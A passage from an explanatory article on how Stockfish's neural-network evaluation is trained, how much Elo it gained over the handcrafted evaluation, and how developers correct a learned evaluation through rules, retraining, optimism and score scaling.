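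Clipping makes the weights hard to interpret. Suppose the output is the sum of the three clipped numbers in the example, weighted by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The output is 0.66 with the knight on f3 and 0.55 with the knight on e5, so the move lowers White's evaluation by 0.11. Without the black queen, the output is 0.53 before the move and 0.62 after it, so the same move raises White's evaluation by 0.09. No single weight determines whether e5 is a good square for the knight, because the effect of the move depends on how close the other pieces have brought each sum to 0 or 1.

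King safety in the handcrafted evaluation had a similar complication, but each of its components had a name. Each sum in the network is an unnamed mixture of all the pieces on the board, and computing a real score involves three rounds of clipping.

### A table inside the network

Sobczyk also gave the network a part that bypasses the small layers. Each input has eight extra numbers, one for each range of piece counts. The program adds up the appropriate number for every piece in each view, takes half the difference between the two views, and adds this directly to the output:

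score = piece-square part + layered part

The piece-square part is a table whose entries people can read. One entry might give the value of a knight on f3 when its own king is on g1 and at least 29 pieces are left. The table has 360,448 entries, far too many to read through, but a reader can look up any piece in any position. The contributions add up exactly, as most contributions did in the handcrafted evaluation.

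Sobczyk added the table because the previous network's scores were too close to zero when one side had much more material, and the direct path made it easier to learn what the pieces are worth. The developers first filled the table with the human-chosen material values of the handcrafted evaluation, and training then changed them.

A table entry is only part of the value the network gives a piece. Training compares only the total score with the target, so it can divide a knight's value between the table and the layers in any way that gives about the right total. For example, if the table values a knight at 3.2 pawns, the layers may add half a pawn in nearly every position with a knight. Stockfish 12 posed a similar problem by penalizing a trapped rook under two headings, but a reader could look up both penalties.

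### What the network learns to predict

Training adjusts the weights until the network's scores come close to a target. Each training position comes with a score, usually from a search, and with the result of the game it came from. Stockfish's training program first converts the score into an expected result P, which is the estimated chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. If R is the actual result (1, ½ or 0), then

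target = λ × P(score) + (1 − λ) × R

and the program minimises the average of

|target − P(network's score)|^k

over all the positions. With k = 2, this is the squared error that Österlund used for Texel.

Suppose the search score corresponds to an expected result of 0.70, the game was drawn, and λ is 0.8. The target is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.66. If the network's score corresponds to 0.58, the error is 0.08. Texel's tuning program tried changes to each weight separately, which would take far too long with 23 million weights. Network training uses calculus to find, for all the weights at once, the direction that would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in its direction. The training program repeats this for batches of 16,384 positions, and a full run with its default settings uses 80 billion positions, counting repeats.

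The developers choose λ. When λ is 0, the network learns only from game results, as Texel's weights did, and when it is 1, the network learns only to imitate the scores. Linmiao Xu began training a larger network with λ at 1, according to the commit message of 31 May 2023 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651* (2023). Game results are a flawed target because every position in a game gets the same result, even those before a blunder that decided it. A score is specific to its position, but it includes the mistakes of the program that produced it. If that program overrates extra material in blocked positions, as Rybka did against Nakamura, a network that imitates it well will overrate it too.

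The training program also has a setting that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. Developers who used it would generally lower the network's evaluations for the side to move, but they could not choose which kinds of position were affected.

### Where the scores came from

According to Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, the first networks learned from the scores the engine gave to millions of positions after searching them to a moderate depth. Many of those scores presumably came from searches that used the handcrafted evaluation, since Stockfish had no other until then. If so, the first networks partly imitated the evaluation terms that people had written.

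By May 2021 the networks were learning from earlier networks. The data for Sobczyk's network consisted of 64 billion positions that Stockfish had generated and scored with its existing network, mostly by searching eight to ten half-moves deep. A new network can improve on its predecessor this way because a search score also takes later moves into account. If a knight can win a queen in three moves, the old network's direct evaluation may not reflect this, but a search using that network will. The new network then learns to score such positions higher without searching.

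Soon afterwards, a different engine, Leela Chess Zero, became the main source of scores. On 14 June 2021 Stockfish began using a network trained on Leela data, which Leela's developers publish under an open licence. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) calls this the first concrete result of cooperation between the two projects. Stockfish 14 was still trained on a mix of Leela's evaluations and Stockfish's own, but by Stockfish 18 the developers could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The Stockfish 19 announcement gives a figure of hundreds of billions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

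Rescoring keeps a position and replaces its score. This lets developers choose the training positions separately from the engine that scores them, two choices that used to go together. Since Stockfish 15.1, for example, the positions have included some from Stockfish's games of Fischer random chess, which starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. All the scores in Stockfish 19's data come from Leela. To the extent that training relies on scores, Stockfish's small network is therefore a fast approximation of Leela's much larger one.

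Vizvezdenec's investigation of the trapped rook led to a line of code with a number in it. Tracing an odd score in Stockfish 19 back through its training would lead to the scores of another neural network, which also has no named terms.

People can at least inspect and repeat the training process. Since version 18, the developers have used standardised recipes that chain its stages together automatically. But a readable recipe doesn't make the result predictable. In August 2026 a developer with the username tony changed the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, mainly to save memory and time. In the new network, the share of zeros among certain intermediate numbers fell from over 60% to about 51%, which slowed the program because it can skip zeros. The network also seemed to benefit more from longer thinking times. The commit message, in Next Chess Move's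 *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), describes both effects as surprising and their cause as unclear.

### The value head

AlphaZero had no other program's scores to imitate. Its network had two outputs, a value head that estimated the result of the game and a policy head that gave a probability for each possible next move. Silver and colleagues trained both on games that the program played against itself, by minimising

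(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. As before, z is the result, from −1 to +1, and v the estimate of it. For each move a, pₐ is the policy head's probability and πₐ is the share of visits the move received in the search. If v was 0.4 and the game ended in a draw, the first part of the error is 0.16. If the game was lost, it is 1.96. The second part is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the search's visits.

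Better estimates led to better searches, which produced stronger games to learn from. The value head learned from game results under the rules of chess, without human judgments of what bishops or pawns are worth. But each result, z, came from a game between two copies of the same program. If AlphaZero played some type of ending badly, it would get poor results there, and its estimate v would fall even if perfect play wins. Österlund had the same worry about Texel and the bishop-and-knight checkmate.

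Leela follows this approach with newer networks. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes a design now used in Leela that represents each of the 64 squares by its own list of numbers. The input normally includes the current position and the previous seven. Each layer updates every square's list with information from the other squares, and the network computes from the position how much weight to give each of them. The value head then averages the 64 lists, reduces the average to 128 numbers, and turns these into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

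These three probabilities contain more information than a single score. A position with a 40% chance of a win, 50% of a draw and 10% of a loss has an expected result of 0.65. A far riskier position, with a 65% chance of a win and 35% of a loss, has the same expected result. Stockfish's training program takes one score per position, which cannot express this difference. But Leela's value head has nothing like Stockfish's piece-square table, so no part of its output is a simple sum over the pieces.

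### People still choose the inputs

Stockfish's developers no longer set the value of a threat, but in November 2025 they chose to give the network threats as inputs. Each new input in this design, called SFNNv10, represents a pair of pieces on particular squares and is 1 if the first piece attacks the square of the second, for example when a white bishop on b2 attacks a black pawn on g7. The network kept its older inputs for pieces relative to the king. The developer sscg13 committed the change on 12 November, and the message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) credits earlier work on three other engines and a discussion of more than 11,000 messages over half a year.

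The threat inputs contain no new information, because the positions of the pieces already determine which pieces attack which. Without these inputs, though, the network would have to compute the attacks itself. The bishop on b2 attacks g7 only if c3, d4, e5 and f6 are all empty, and a network with a few small layers has little capacity for thousands of such calculations. The developers' later changes fit this explanation. According to a Stockfish (2026) release note of 18 February, the accumulator had become much smaller since the threat inputs were introduced, which made it practical to double the next layer from 16 numbers to 32.

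The developers soon found that they could remove some of the new inputs. On 4 February 2026, sscg13 removed those for attacks on kings in a version called SFNNv11. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026), this saved 13 megabytes and a little work on each update. These inputs were probably unnecessary because Stockfish does not evaluate positions in which a king is in check, so an input for an enemy piece attacking the king would always be 0 when the program needs a score. Two weeks later, all the threat inputs involving kings had been removed, as Carlos Esparza noted in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026).

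In April a developer with the username anematode added inputs for a pawn blocked by another pawn in front of it, which the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) describes as pawns pushing against other pawns. Stockfish 19 dropped more threat inputs as redundant and added what its developers call pawn-pair features. The name suggests inputs for two pawns on particular squares, which are the basis of what chess players call pawn structure.

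The handcrafted evaluation also used blocked pawns, in its penalty for rooks on closed files, and the person who wrote such a rule also chose its number and sign. For each of the network's new inputs, Anematode wrote only the condition, and training then set hundreds of weights. The effect of those weights on the score depends on the other pieces, so a developer who thinks the network underrates blocked pawns can't correct it by raising a single number.

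A network's inputs can be much closer to the terms of a handcrafted evaluation than Stockfish's are. A small published network, *sable chess net*, adds 166 inputs to the 768 for pieces and squares. These include mobility, passed pawns, isolated pawns, rooks on open files, the bishop pair and the pawns sheltering the king. A chess player would recognise nearly every name, but would have to study the trained weights to find out whether and when the network rewards a sheltered king.

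A network's evaluation can still reflect a feature after the input for that feature is removed. Stockfish's network can still respond to danger around the king after the removal of the king threats, because it still receives the position of every piece relative to the king. Some weights in the file also have no meaning. In April 2026 the developers found that the weights for impossible threats, which no position can switch on, held random values between −1 and 1 left over from training, according to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260409-1953* (2026). Anyone interpreting the weights would first have had to work out which threats can occur on a chessboard.

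## What did a readable evaluation cost in playing strength?

From August 2020 to July 2023, Stockfish contained both the handcrafted and the learned evaluation. One setting switched between them, so the developers could play the engine against itself and change only the evaluation. When they added the network, the version using it was about 90 Elo stronger. Later figures are as high as 250 Elo, but most of them include the effect of other changes to the engine.

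### The first measurement

Next Chess Move's *Add NNUE evaluation* reproduces the commit message of August 2020, which reports two matches on Fishtest. In the first, each side had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. The version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a lead of 92.8 Elo. In the second match, with twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one, it led by 89.5 Elo after 40,000 games. For comparison, the trapped rook correction had gained about 1.5 Elo.

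Stockfish played better with the network even though it searched about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much such a slowdown weakens the engine. On a version from August 2023, the developers switched off the shortcut that reuses the first layer's sums. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish wiki, reports that this cut the engine's speed by 46% and lowered its strength by about 68 Elo. If halving the speed had a similar effect in 2020, the network would have been some 150 Elo stronger than the handcrafted evaluation at equal speed.

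Slow code made the networks play worse before the developers adopted them. In the forum thread *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020), a volunteer who trained early networks recalled that one from 27 June was 60 to 100 Elo weaker than Stockfish. Around 10 July, another programmer fixed the compiled program, and the same network was then 30 Elo stronger than Stockfish.

The search was also a handicap, since the developers had spent years tuning it around the classical scores. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635* (2020), Vizvezdenec wrote on 8 August that the search now seemed far from optimal, especially the parts that use the evaluation directly. A first adjustment, which let the engine skip more unpromising moves, passed both of its tests. The 90 Elo therefore probably understates how much better the network's scores were.

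### Larger gaps, looser comparisons

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was about 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers (*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). According to Stockfish's release note, the gain came from the network together with a retuning of the whole engine. Some of the gain also came before the network was added. In the thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), one user estimated that the last versions without it were 25 to 30 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, but based this on matches of only 200 games. Oliver Brausch replied that this was far too few to measure such a difference.

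The choice of openings also changes the figure. The project's wiki has results for Stockfish 7 to 15 in very fast games (5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move) started from three collections of openings. The table gives each version's gain over the one before.

| Versions | First collection | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 57 | 64 | 56 |
| 10 to 11 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 11 to 12 | 174 | 217 | 174 |
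| 12 to 13 | 71 | 78 | 65 |
| 13 to 14 | 77 | 75 | 67 |
| 14 to 15 | 74 | 50 | 42 |

The Elo gain at Stockfish 12 is at least five times the gain at the step before it in every column, so the jump is real. But changing only the openings changes its size by more than 40 Elo.

Part of the improvement seems to have been in endgames. According to the same wiki page, access to six-piece tablebases added 15.8 Elo to Stockfish 11, but only 7.2 to Stockfish 12 and 2.7 to Stockfish 15, presumably because the later versions already played these endings better without help.

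By January 2024 the project's documentation described the classical evaluation as about 250 Elo weaker, with no match cited for the figure. Next Chess Move found a similar gap when it played the build of 6 August 2020, which had the network switched off by default, against Stockfish 15 in sets of about 500 games. The old build trailed by 235 to 268 Elo, and in one set it won 8 games and lost 332. But Stockfish 15 also had more than a year and a half of improvements to the search.

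Those improvements helped the classical evaluation too. A user in the thread that Soszynski started ran Stockfish 16 without its network and found it 30 to 40 Elo stronger in fast games than the last version before the network was added. The classical evaluation had changed little in between, so most of this gain probably came from the search.

### Three years as a hybrid

The developers found a use for the classical code within hours of adding the network. When one side is a rook ahead, almost any evaluation will show which player is winning, and the engine gains more from searching faster than from a more precise score. On the evening of 6 August, a developer with the username MJZ1977 restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records. The limit was a difference of about 2.5 pawns, according to a developers'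 post quoted in *Stockfish NNUE = +90 Elo* (2020). When the difference was larger, the engine used the classical code, which ran twice as fast.

The hybrid beat the pure network by 560 wins to 400 in the faster test and by 287 to 183 in the slower one. Counting draws, the gains were roughly 18 and 11 Elo. Vizvezdenec soon refined the rule so that the engine used the classical evaluation more often when fewer than three pawns were left, on the reasoning that positions with more pawns are usually harder to evaluate (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926*, 2020).

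Mixing two evaluations caused a problem because minimax compares the scores of different leaves. Suppose the classical code gives one leaf +270 and the network gives another +240. The search ranks the first higher, but if the network's scale runs lower, the second may be better. On 14 August, the developer mstembera rescaled the network's scores to match the classical ones more closely, which made Stockfish slightly stronger. The commit message is in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200814-1439* (2020).

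Stockfish could still print its thirteen terms for a position, but they now determined the score only when one side was far ahead in material, which is when a user least needs an explanation. In a balanced middlegame, the engine used a different evaluation, so the printed terms did not explain its score.

### The removal

*Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) lists the July 2023 change that deleted the classical code under the name of Joost VandeVondele, one of the project's maintainers. The developers measured the effect on playing strength in three matches of 100,000 games each. Without the classical code, Stockfish lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo, with margins of error of about 1 Elo. In the first match, the new version scored 49,662 points, 338 short of an even result.

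The commit message, as Next Chess Move reproduces it, gives mainly practical reasons. The maintainers saw little point in maintaining a quarter of the program's code for such a small gain, or in working to combine it better with the network. They expected the loss to shrink further in longer games. They had also waited five releases for the old code to provide inputs to the network or the search, but it never did. (Chess knowledge did return in 2025, with the threat inputs.) Finally, they thought removing the code might encourage someone to build a faster, less accurate network for easy positions.

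The message's description of the classical evaluation as "frozen" is nearly right. Developers were still adjusting its rules for rooks in November 2020 and removed a small bonus in May 2021, but they had stopped putting much work into it.

In *About removal of classical evaluation*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, one user objected that the change would have failed the usual test for simplifications, which requires that they not make the engine weaker. All three losses are larger than their margins of error, which supports the objection. The user added that 2 or 3 Elo is a lot for an engine this strong, because gains shrink as play improves. Another participant later answered that a second, smaller network now did the old code's job and was worth more Elo.

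Linmiao Xu added the small network in January 2024, six months after the removal of the classical evaluation. In the meantime, Stéphane Nicolet had added a function that only counts material, which one forum user mistook for the return of the classical evaluation. The small network, which has 128 sums in its first layer, took over the last task of the readable code. Xu trained it only on positions with a large material difference, according to the commit message in Bandihole (2024), *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev*.

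Stockfish 16 still contained the classical evaluation, as the user who ran it without a network found, although Chess Programming Wiki dates the removal to that version. The first release without the classical evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, which was up to 27 Elo stronger than Stockfish 16, according to Stockfish's announcement.

### Was the old evaluation more human?

The longest argument about the removal took place in Soszynski's thread. The programmer amchess, who develops a Stockfish derivative called ShashChess, thought removing the classical evaluation was a very bad idea. Amchess argued that it had about a dozen terms that correspond to ideas in strategy books, so a program could switch some of them off to imitate a player who has not learned them yet. Stockfish's own handicap setting only causes the engine to make random mistakes more often at lower levels. A student could also compare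 the two evaluations to see where ordinary chess principles no longer explain the network's scores, and amchess reported that many grandmasters found this useful.

A participant with the username syzygy replied that the classical evaluation had never played like a human and had always produced typical computer chess, which got better every year. Syzygy said that official Stockfish had never let users change the evaluation's terms, and that its handicap setting had never worked by switching terms off. Anyone who wanted the old code could run an old version or maintain a modified one. Syzygy added that if later changes made the old code harder to keep working, that would only confirm that the developers were right to drop it.

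The two were partly talking about different things. The terms had human names, as amchess said, but that does not make the engine play like a human. Without the king-safety term, it would still search millions of positions per second and detect most of the attacks that a beginner overlooks. Nobody in the thread tested whether switching terms off produces convincing human errors. Another participant suggested training a network on the games of players at the desired level, as the Maia project does, though amchess thought this took much more time.

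Comparing the evaluations is also of limited help to a student. In the example with the thirteen terms, the classical evaluation was −1.00 and the network's was +1.54. The student can infer that the network's score reflects something in White's position that the terms omit or underweight, but cannot tell from the terms what it is.

On maintenance, syzygy had the better argument, since amchess already maintained a separate program and could keep the old evaluation there. Most users had no such program. In August 2020, Louis Zulli had asked the developers to let users choose among the network, the hybrid and the classical evaluation, because many people cannot edit and recompile code. Until July 2023, users could choose the hybrid or the classical evaluation, but not the network alone. After that, some could still use an old version on the chess site Lichess. The version listed there as "Stockfish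 11" was actually the last purely classical one, according to a post in *what is the difference btw SF16 7MB & SF16 40MB*.

By the end of the thread, syzygy called the removal a judgement call and acknowledged that it must have been bitter for the people who had worked on the old evaluation. But syzygy found it hard to justify using Fishtest's computers on code that no longer made Stockfish stronger. Keeping the code only as an optional printout would not have lowered Stockfish's Elo, but it would have taken work, and the printout would not have explained any of the engine's moves.

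### How much of the gap is due to legibility?

The match of August 2020 compared two evaluations that differed greatly in size as well as readability. The classical evaluation had many hundreds of numbers, while the network had millions, which training had fitted to the scores of millions of positions. Size alone can produce a gap in strength as large as the one between the classical evaluation and the first networks. *Stockfish Small Net Experiment* (Eduard, 2023) reports that a 12-megabyte network, released by VandeVondele in January 2023, lost to the main network by about 100 Elo on Fishtest, although people can read neither of them.

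After 2020, almost all the resources also went to the neural networks. Developers made the networks larger and trained them on Leela's data, and by the time of Stockfish 16 they could test new ideas on tens of thousands of processor cores. They also adapted the search to the network's scores, which put the classical evaluation at a disadvantage whenever someone switched it back on. The 250 Elo gap therefore partly reflects the fact that work on the classical evaluation had stopped while work on the networks continued. More work would probably have improved the classical evaluation, but the table above gives little reason to think it would have caught up, since the whole engine, including the search, gained only about 30 Elo between Stockfish 10 and 11.

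A learned evaluation also beat a handcrafted one in Chinese chess, but the handcrafted one was very simple. In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Medina (2024) replaced the handcrafted evaluation of their own engine with a small network and gained about 100 Elo, winning 65% of the games against the old version. The old evaluation consisted only of piece-square tables, which ignore how the pieces work together, and the engine fell into well-known opening traps. Tan and Medina also trained networks on a more complex handcrafted evaluation, with terms for mobility and trapped pieces, and found that their method worked there too, but they give no Elo figure for that case. The 100 Elo gain therefore reflects the weakness of a very simple evaluation at least as much as the strength lost by keeping an evaluation readable.

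Their experiment does show that a network can improve on a handcrafted evaluation without learning from a better player. The network beat the piece-square tables even though its training scores came from those tables.

An unreadable evaluation can also be weak. The first version of *sable chess net* received only the 768 inputs for pieces and squares, and it played 165 Elo worse than the handcrafted evaluation it was meant to replace. Its developer tried first layers of 16 to 128 numbers, concluded that size was not the problem, and fixed the weakness by adding the inputs for textbook features. In a network this small, the knowledge that people had written down contributed more to playing strength than what training could learn from piece locations alone.

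To measure how much playing strength is lost by making an evaluation readable, someone would have to train two evaluations on the same positions, give them the same time per position, and restrict one of them to a sum of named terms. The Stockfish matches only compared a particular handcrafted evaluation with particular networks. Volunteers had worked on the handcrafted evaluation for twelve years, and it was probably the best in chess. Networks that other volunteers had trained for a few weeks beat it by 90 Elo, even though they ran at half the speed.

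## How is a learned evaluation corrected when it is wrong?

When Stockfish gave too little weight to trapped rooks, Vizvezdenec raised the number that set that weight. The network has no such number, so the developers have corrected it by adding a rule outside the network, training it on different positions, putting its output through a formula, and letting the search adjust scores as it runs. Researchers can also change a network's internal numbers while it is running, but Stockfish does not use this method.

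### A rule outside the network

In Chess960 (Fischer random chess), a game can start with a white bishop on a1 behind a white pawn on b2. The pawn blocks the bishop's only diagonal, so the bishop cannot move until the pawn does. The classical evaluation penalized this. Vizvezdenec (2021) explained in *Dev Builds » 20210319-1058* that the network had not learned to do so because its training data contained no Chess960 games.

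The pattern cannot occur in normal chess, because a bishop can reach a1 only through b2, and a white pawn on b2 has been there since the start of the game. The network had separate inputs for the bishop and the pawn, but no training position activated both. In normal games a bishop on a1 usually has an open diagonal, so training may even have given a bishop on that square favorable weights.

Vizvezdenec took the penalty from the classical evaluation and added it to the network's score. Fishtest did not support Chess960 at the time, so the test ran on private computers. The new version won 2,226 games, lost 993 and drew 6,781, a gain of about 40 Elo. In 420 of the 960 starting positions, each side has a bishop in a corner. If the same share of test games began from those positions and the patch made no difference elsewhere, it was worth about 100 Elo in the games where it applied.

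This correction was as precise as anything in the handcrafted evaluation, and anyone who read the rule could work out its side effects in advance. The rule could never apply in normal chess, so its only effect there could be the time taken by one extra check. This was confirmed on Fishtest in 30,560 normal games, of which the new version won 2,701 and lost 2,636. Eight days later mstembera (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210327-1603*, simplified the rule and played 40,000 Chess960 games with the network switched on, of which one version won 9,646 and the other 9,647.

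Such a rule helps only with a fault that someone has noticed and can define by the position of the pieces. If a later network learned that cornered bishops are bad, the program would penalize them twice, once in the network's evaluation and once through the rule.

### Chess960 in the training data

In 2022 the developers replaced the network with one whose last round of training included many positions from doubly random Chess960, where White's and Black's pieces start in different orders. The commit message, in Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*, reports tests against the previous version. The table gives the gains in Elo, which for normal chess are calculated from the wins and losses.

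| Type of chess | Fast games | Slower games |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +1 | +3 |
| Chess960 | +30 | +16 |
| Doubly random | +55 | +41 |

The developers had also changed the error formula that training minimises, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. But a general increase in strength would not explain why the gain in doubly random chess was more than ten times the gain in normal chess.

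The previous version probably still had the bishop rule, since dropping it without a replacement would have lowered its Chess960 rating by about 40 Elo. If so, the retrained network beat the old network and the rule together. By the end of 2022 the evaluation code no longer added the rule to the network's score, so the patch lasted less than two years.

With this method the developers could choose which type of game to train on, but not which fault to correct. Training can therefore also correct faults in Chess960 that nobody has identified, but nobody can point to the place where the network now penalises a cornered bishop. The commit message reports improved match results, but no scores for positions with such a bishop.

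Retraining also changes the score of every other position. The new network at first failed its tests in normal chess, and the developers had to adjust the factor that scaled its output. By then Fishtest could run Chess960 games, so they could at least measure the effect on all three types of chess. Stockfish 15.1, the first release with a network trained on the new data, was up to 50 Elo stronger than Stockfish 15 in doubly random games.

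### The failure of contempt

An evaluation normally scores an equal position as zero, whoever the opponent is. But a much stronger player can expect to win some equal positions, and should avoid exchanging pieces into a dead draw. Contempt accounts for this by adding a bonus for one side. Stockfish introduced it in version 9, and syzygy1 (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549*, added a menu that let people analysing a game apply it to White, Black, both or neither.

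Syzygy explained the method in the forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (Birchfield, 2021). Stockfish added the full bonus c to the middlegame total and half of it to the endgame total, so the blended score, leaving out the endgame factor s, rose by

p × c + (1 − p) × c/2

where p is the phase. With c at 24 centipawns, Stockfish's own side gained 24 with all the pieces on the board and 12 with only pawns left. A draw by repetition still counted as zero, so the program preferred to keep playing, and preferably with many pieces. Birchfield objected that the bonus distorted the score for users of sites such as Lichess, who could not turn it off. Syzygy answered that Lichess could have set it to zero.

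*Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (Nicolet, 2021) removed the contempt setting on 21 June 2021. The developers had tried hard to make contempt work with the network, but nothing worked. They kept a smaller part of the mechanism, which varies during the search, and renamed it "trend".

Syzygy first thought the network was incompatible with Stockfish's form of contempt, because the network has no separate middlegame and endgame totals to adjust, but withdrew this claim a day later. The program can calculate the bonus separately and add it to any score, including a network's, as the formula shows. Syzygy then found an earlier Fishtest trial of something similar, which had no clear effect. Two other users pointed out that Komodo Dragon, a rival engine with a network, still had a working contempt setting.

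The choice of test may be part of the explanation. Another participant, Michel, said the real purpose of contempt was to play against weaker opponents, and thought its success against an equal copy had probably been an accident. Fishtest normally plays one version of Stockfish against another that is almost as strong, so a contempt setting could do what its users want and still gain nothing in those games.

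### Optimism and the fifty-move rule

Five months later Nicolet brought back part of the idea. By then Stockfish was multiplying the network's output by a factor that fell from 1.8 early in the middlegame to 0.9 in pure endgames. This made it avoid exchanges when it was ahead and seek them when it was behind. A raw score of +100 became +180 with most of the pieces on the board, but only +90 after exchanges. For a raw score of −100, exchanges raised the scaled score from −180 to −90.

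Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*, added a small value called optimism to the raw score before this multiplication. If the raw score is −5 and the optimism is +10, the sum is +5, and the program keeps the pieces on the board although its position is slightly worse. Nicolet wrote that optimism differed from contempt because the developers had accepted it for gaining Elo against the existing version, and because it left the displayed scores unchanged on average.

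In 165,048 fast games, the new version won 41,705 and lost 41,611, too small a lead to pass the test. It passed in slower games, with 30,762 wins and 30,287 losses out of 121,656. The formulas also had parameters that made the relation between the displayed score and the expected result asymmetric. Atumanian removed these parameters in September 2022 as a side effect of simplifying the code (Atumanian, 2022, *Dev Builds » 20220917-0713*).

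The program still uses optimism, which it recalculates before each deeper round of search. Stockfish's code from early 2026 turns the network's output into a score as follows. Let a be the piece-square part of the output, b the layered part, d the difference between them without its sign, and o the optimism. The material m is 534 for each pawn on the board plus the values of all the other pieces, and r is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. Then

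n = (125a + 131b) / 128 × (1 − d / 18,236)

k = o × (1 + d / 476)

v = (n × (77,871 + m) + k × (7,191 + m)) / 77,871

score = v × (1 − r / 199)

If a = 200, b = 100, o = 50 and m = 20,000, all in the program's internal units, then the difference d is 100, so n is about 296 and k is about 60.5. That makes v about 393, including 21 from optimism. If exchanges reduce m to 5,000 and nothing else changes, v falls to about 325.

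The last line adjusts the score for the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. After 40 such half-moves, the score of 393 falls to about 314, and one half-move before the limit it is about 198.

The developers wrote this damping for the handcrafted evaluation, two months before they added the network. They meant it mainly for fortresses, positions where the weaker side can hold because the opponent has no way to break through. An evaluation that counts material may show a large advantage there while the stronger side moves its pieces back and forth. Stockfish had handled this by lowering one of its terms, but that term affected mainly endgames, so the change did little in fortresses with queens and rooks. Lowering the term could even raise the score. For example, if the middlegame total was +200, the endgame total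 −100 and the phase 0.6, the blend was +80, and shrinking the endgame total to zero raised it to +120. Nicolet (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200610-1107*, therefore applied the damping directly to the final score.

The damping stayed in use after the evaluation it was made for was replaced, because it needs only a score and a counter. But it is crude. A winning plan that takes 20 quiet moves loses as much of its score as an equally long attack that cannot succeed. A pawn move also resets the counter and restores the full score, so a program that overrates its position can favor a pawn move even if this opens the position for its opponent. The developers can predict these effects from the formula, but they have to run games to find out whether the benefits outweigh them.

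### Leela's contempt setting

Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so its developers had more to adjust. In 2020 they introduced a setting that changed the value of a draw, but it had little effect on the openings Leela chose. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a new method that changes the probabilities themselves according to the players' ratings.

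The method treats the result of a game as an advantage μ plus random variation of size s. White wins if the sum is above 1, Black wins if it is below −1, and anything in between is a draw. The probabilities of a win and a loss for White are then

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s))

L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

The program calculates μ and s from the network's W and L. It then shifts μ in favour of the stronger player, changes s to match the players' accuracy, and calculates new probabilities.

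Suppose the network gives White a 25% chance of a win, 60% of a draw and 15% of a loss, which corresponds to a μ of 0.22 and an s of 0.71. If contempt raises μ by 0.3 and s stays the same, the chances become 34%, 56% and 10%, and White's expected result rises from 0.55 to 0.62. A position with a 98% chance of a draw has a much smaller s, so contempt hardly changes its chances. Leela therefore rates uncertain positions higher when it is the stronger side. Stockfish's old bonus had a similar purpose, but it used the number of pieces left as a sign that a position was still open, while Leela uses the network's estimate of the chance of a draw.

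Lichess's *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* shows the effect of a rating difference on the evaluation of one game. With Black rated 2800 and White 2700, Black's winning chances rose and White's fell throughout, but the shape of the graph hardly changed.

Setting the ratings does not correct any particular misjudgement, so a network that overrates blocked positions will still overrate them. It also doesn't change the policy head, so the search still begins with the moves Leela would consider against an equal opponent. The Leela Chess Zero developers therefore recommend searching at least 10,000 positions. In their tests, Leela played reasonably when it started without a rook and a knight, but poorly when it started without a bishop that would otherwise have been blocked in.

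### A new meaning for the centipawn

Stockfish used to convert internal units to centipawns by dividing by 208, the classical value of a pawn in the endgame, and multiplying by 100. After the developers adopted the network, nothing kept the network's scores on that scale. In *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, VandeVondele (2022) listed the score at which Stockfish had a 50% chance of winning against itself.

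| Date | Centipawns on the old scale | Internal units |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 113 | 237 |
| June 2021 | 115 | 240 |
| April 2022 | 134 | 279 |
| July 2022 | 167 | 348 |

In July 2022, Stockfish displayed a score of +1.67 for a position about as good as one it had scored at +1.13 two years earlier. On 5 November, VandeVondele changed the conversion to displayed scores so that a 50% chance of winning always appears as +1.00, or 100 centipawns.

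The fault was in the meaning of the number, which the developers could define exactly, and they could check the repair against game results. They also knew the repair would not affect play, because Stockfish converts the number only after comparing moves. For the same reason, the conversion cannot correct a misjudged position, so if Stockfish ranks a bad position above a good one, it still does so on the new scale.

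The repair also has to be updated. In January 2024 the scores drifted upward after the developers added the second network. Nurnberg (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, raised the number of internal units per 100 centipawns from 328 to 345, using about 200 million positions. A score has no such meaning when the search reaches a position that the tablebases give as won. Stockfish then shows a value close to 200 pawns, according to a copy of its FAQ.

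### Corrections learned during the search

A search often shows that the evaluation of a position was wrong. The evaluation may be +80, for example, while a search several moves ahead gives +30. Stockfish used to keep that result only for the position itself. With correction history, an idea from the engine Caissa, it also adjusts the scores of similar positions.

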